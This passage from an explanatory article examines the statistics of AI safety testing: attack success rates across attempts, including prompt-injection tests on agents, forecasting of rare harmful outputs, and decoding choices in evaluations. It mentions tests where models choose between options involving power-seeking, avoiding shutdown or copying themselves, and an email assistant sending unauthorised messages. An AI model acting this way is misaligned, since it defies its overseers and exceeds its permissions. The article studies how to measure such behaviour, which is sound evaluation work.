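Readers can also easily lose track of how many attempts a percentage covers. For its tests of chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan states the chance that an attack succeeds "within one attempt", which is a behaviour rate. For a different test, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". Fifteen attempts can't produce that percentage, so the figure is probably the chance of at least one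 success in 15 attempts. If so, the average success rate of a single attempt could be as low as 17%.

Gray Swan's November competition, in which members of the public tried to make models misbehave, shows the same gap between one attempt and many. About 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages succeeded, while 26% of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average. If everyone had sent that many, each with a 2.8% chance of succeeding, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, so either a few people sent most of the messages or the chance of success varied greatly.

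System cards cover far more tests, and their summaries describe the results in words. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's rate of harmless responses as "slightly lower" than its predecessor's, and its results on election integrity as slightly lower too, "but within the margin of error". These sentences give the direction of the changes without the rates, the number of answers, the temperature or the size of the margin. A summary has to leave things out, but "within the margin of error" means little without the size of the margin, because a very small test would have a margin wide enough to include almost any decline.

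For the worst and rarest acts, the rate measured in a test may not be the deciding evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A developer may test a thousand requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones and colleagues try to predict the model's behaviour at that larger scale by measuring how often each test request produces a given behaviour, even when the rate is tiny, and studying how the highest rates grow as the set of requests gets larger.

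Let $Q(n)$ be the rate that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the highest rate among $n$ requests. Drawing on extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, they assume that for large $n$ a transformed version of this rate rises in a straight line with $\log n$:

$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) = \alpha + \beta \log n$$

Removing the outer logarithm gives a power law:

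$$-\log Q(n) = e^{-\alpha}\, n^{-\beta}$$

Each tenfold increase in requests therefore multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. If the highest rate is 1 in 10,000 among 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 requests, the base-10 value of $-\log Q$ falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. It would then be 2.25 at 10,000 requests and about 1.69 at 100,000.

| Requests | Highest behaviour rate |
|---|---|
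| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

In practice, they fit the line to the ten highest rates in the test set. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed rates of all the requests.

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In most experiments the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence or keyword, so the researchers could compute its probability without sampling. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against much larger sets. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

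| Forecast | Fit to the highest rates | Fit to all rates |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with a rate above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but the errors varied widely. The forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the rates were so small that even an error of a large factor made little absolute difference. The method underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it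 is.

A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues was closer to what a developer would want to know. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and counted the answers that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest rate were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed one half 75% of the time.

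The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On such a question, a greedy test would not detect a rise from 1% to 49% in the probability of the bad option. When no prompt in the test set had given the bad option a probability above 50%, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average.

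The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. This assumption is weakest for harmful requests, where the stakes are highest, because people who want harmful instructions will change their approach when it fails. The largest sets in the experiments were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, whereas forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

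### A tested defence of temperature zero

Researchers can still use greedy decoding for a claim about an average if someone checks it. Burkert and colleagues did this for M-GATE, their benchmark of grammar and translation, by running five models at both temperature zero and the default temperature.

The researchers used an equivalence test, in which they had to show that the real difference between the settings was smaller than the largest difference they were willing to ignore, here five points out of 100. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference. With little data, there is usually too little evidence to reject that assumption, and a careless reader may take this as proof that the settings are interchangeable. Requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the five-point margin amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a fall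 of five points or more and the other a rise of that size.

Two invented results show how a significance test differs from an equivalence test. A change of +1 with an interval from −7 to +9 is not statistically significant, but it fails the equivalence test because a large change remains possible. A change of −3 with an interval from −4 to −2 is significant, but it passes the equivalence test because the whole interval lies within the range counted as small.

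The two failures, DeepSeek V4 Flash on grammar and Qwen 3.6 Max on translation, mean that the data couldn't exclude a difference of more than five points between the settings. They don't show that there was one. A model could also pass even if its score had changed. Grok 4.3 passed on translation although its score fell by 3.3 points at the default temperature. Its interval can't have extended below −5, so if it was roughly symmetrical, its upper end was at about −1.6 or lower and it excluded zero. The fall was probably real, but small enough to ignore under the chosen margin.

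Whether a five-point margin is sensible depends on the conclusion. One of M-GATE's main findings is that models that translate competently often judge grammar little better than chance. The best model scored only 0.36 on a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A shift of a few points would not change that finding, so greedy decoding seems a reasonable choice for it. The same margin would be too wide for a rare unwanted act, whose rate could rise from 0.1% to 5% and still count as equivalent.

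### No unwanted acts in 100 runs

Suppose a company tests an email assistant that should never send a message without permission. In one test, it gives the assistant 100 different prompts, decodes greedily and sees no unauthorised messages. In another, it gives the assistant a single prompt, samples 100 answers at temperature 1 and again sees none. The two tests support different claims, even though both had 100 runs and no unauthorised messages.

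If the company drew the 100 prompts at random from real requests, the greedy test shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such requests have a greedy answer that sends an unauthorised message. That bound is what the company needs if the assistant will decode greedily. If the assistant will sample, it could still send unauthorised messages fairly often on any of the tested prompts.

The sampling test puts the same 3% limit on the behaviour rate, but only for its one prompt at temperature 1.

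Two assistants might each send an unauthorised message in 5% of sampled runs overall. The first sends one in 5% of sampled runs on every prompt, but never under greedy decoding. The second always sends one on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. The table shows the chance that each test finds no unauthorised messages. The last row adds a third test, which samples one answer to each of 100 prompts.

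| Test | 5% rate on every prompt | Always, on 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one greedy answer each | 100% | 0.6% |
| One prompt, 100 sampled answers | 0.6% | 95% |
| 100 prompts, one sampled answer each | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The third test would almost certainly catch either assistant sending an unauthorised message, for about the same cost. Of the three tests, it best supports a claim about the average rate. But a single unauthorised message wouldn't show which kind of assistant the company has, so the company would need to resample the prompt that produced it.

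Even a clean result from the third test can't show that an assistant never sends an unauthorised message. An assistant that does so once in 1,000 runs would pass the test about 90% of the time, and then send about ten such messages in its first 10,000 uses.
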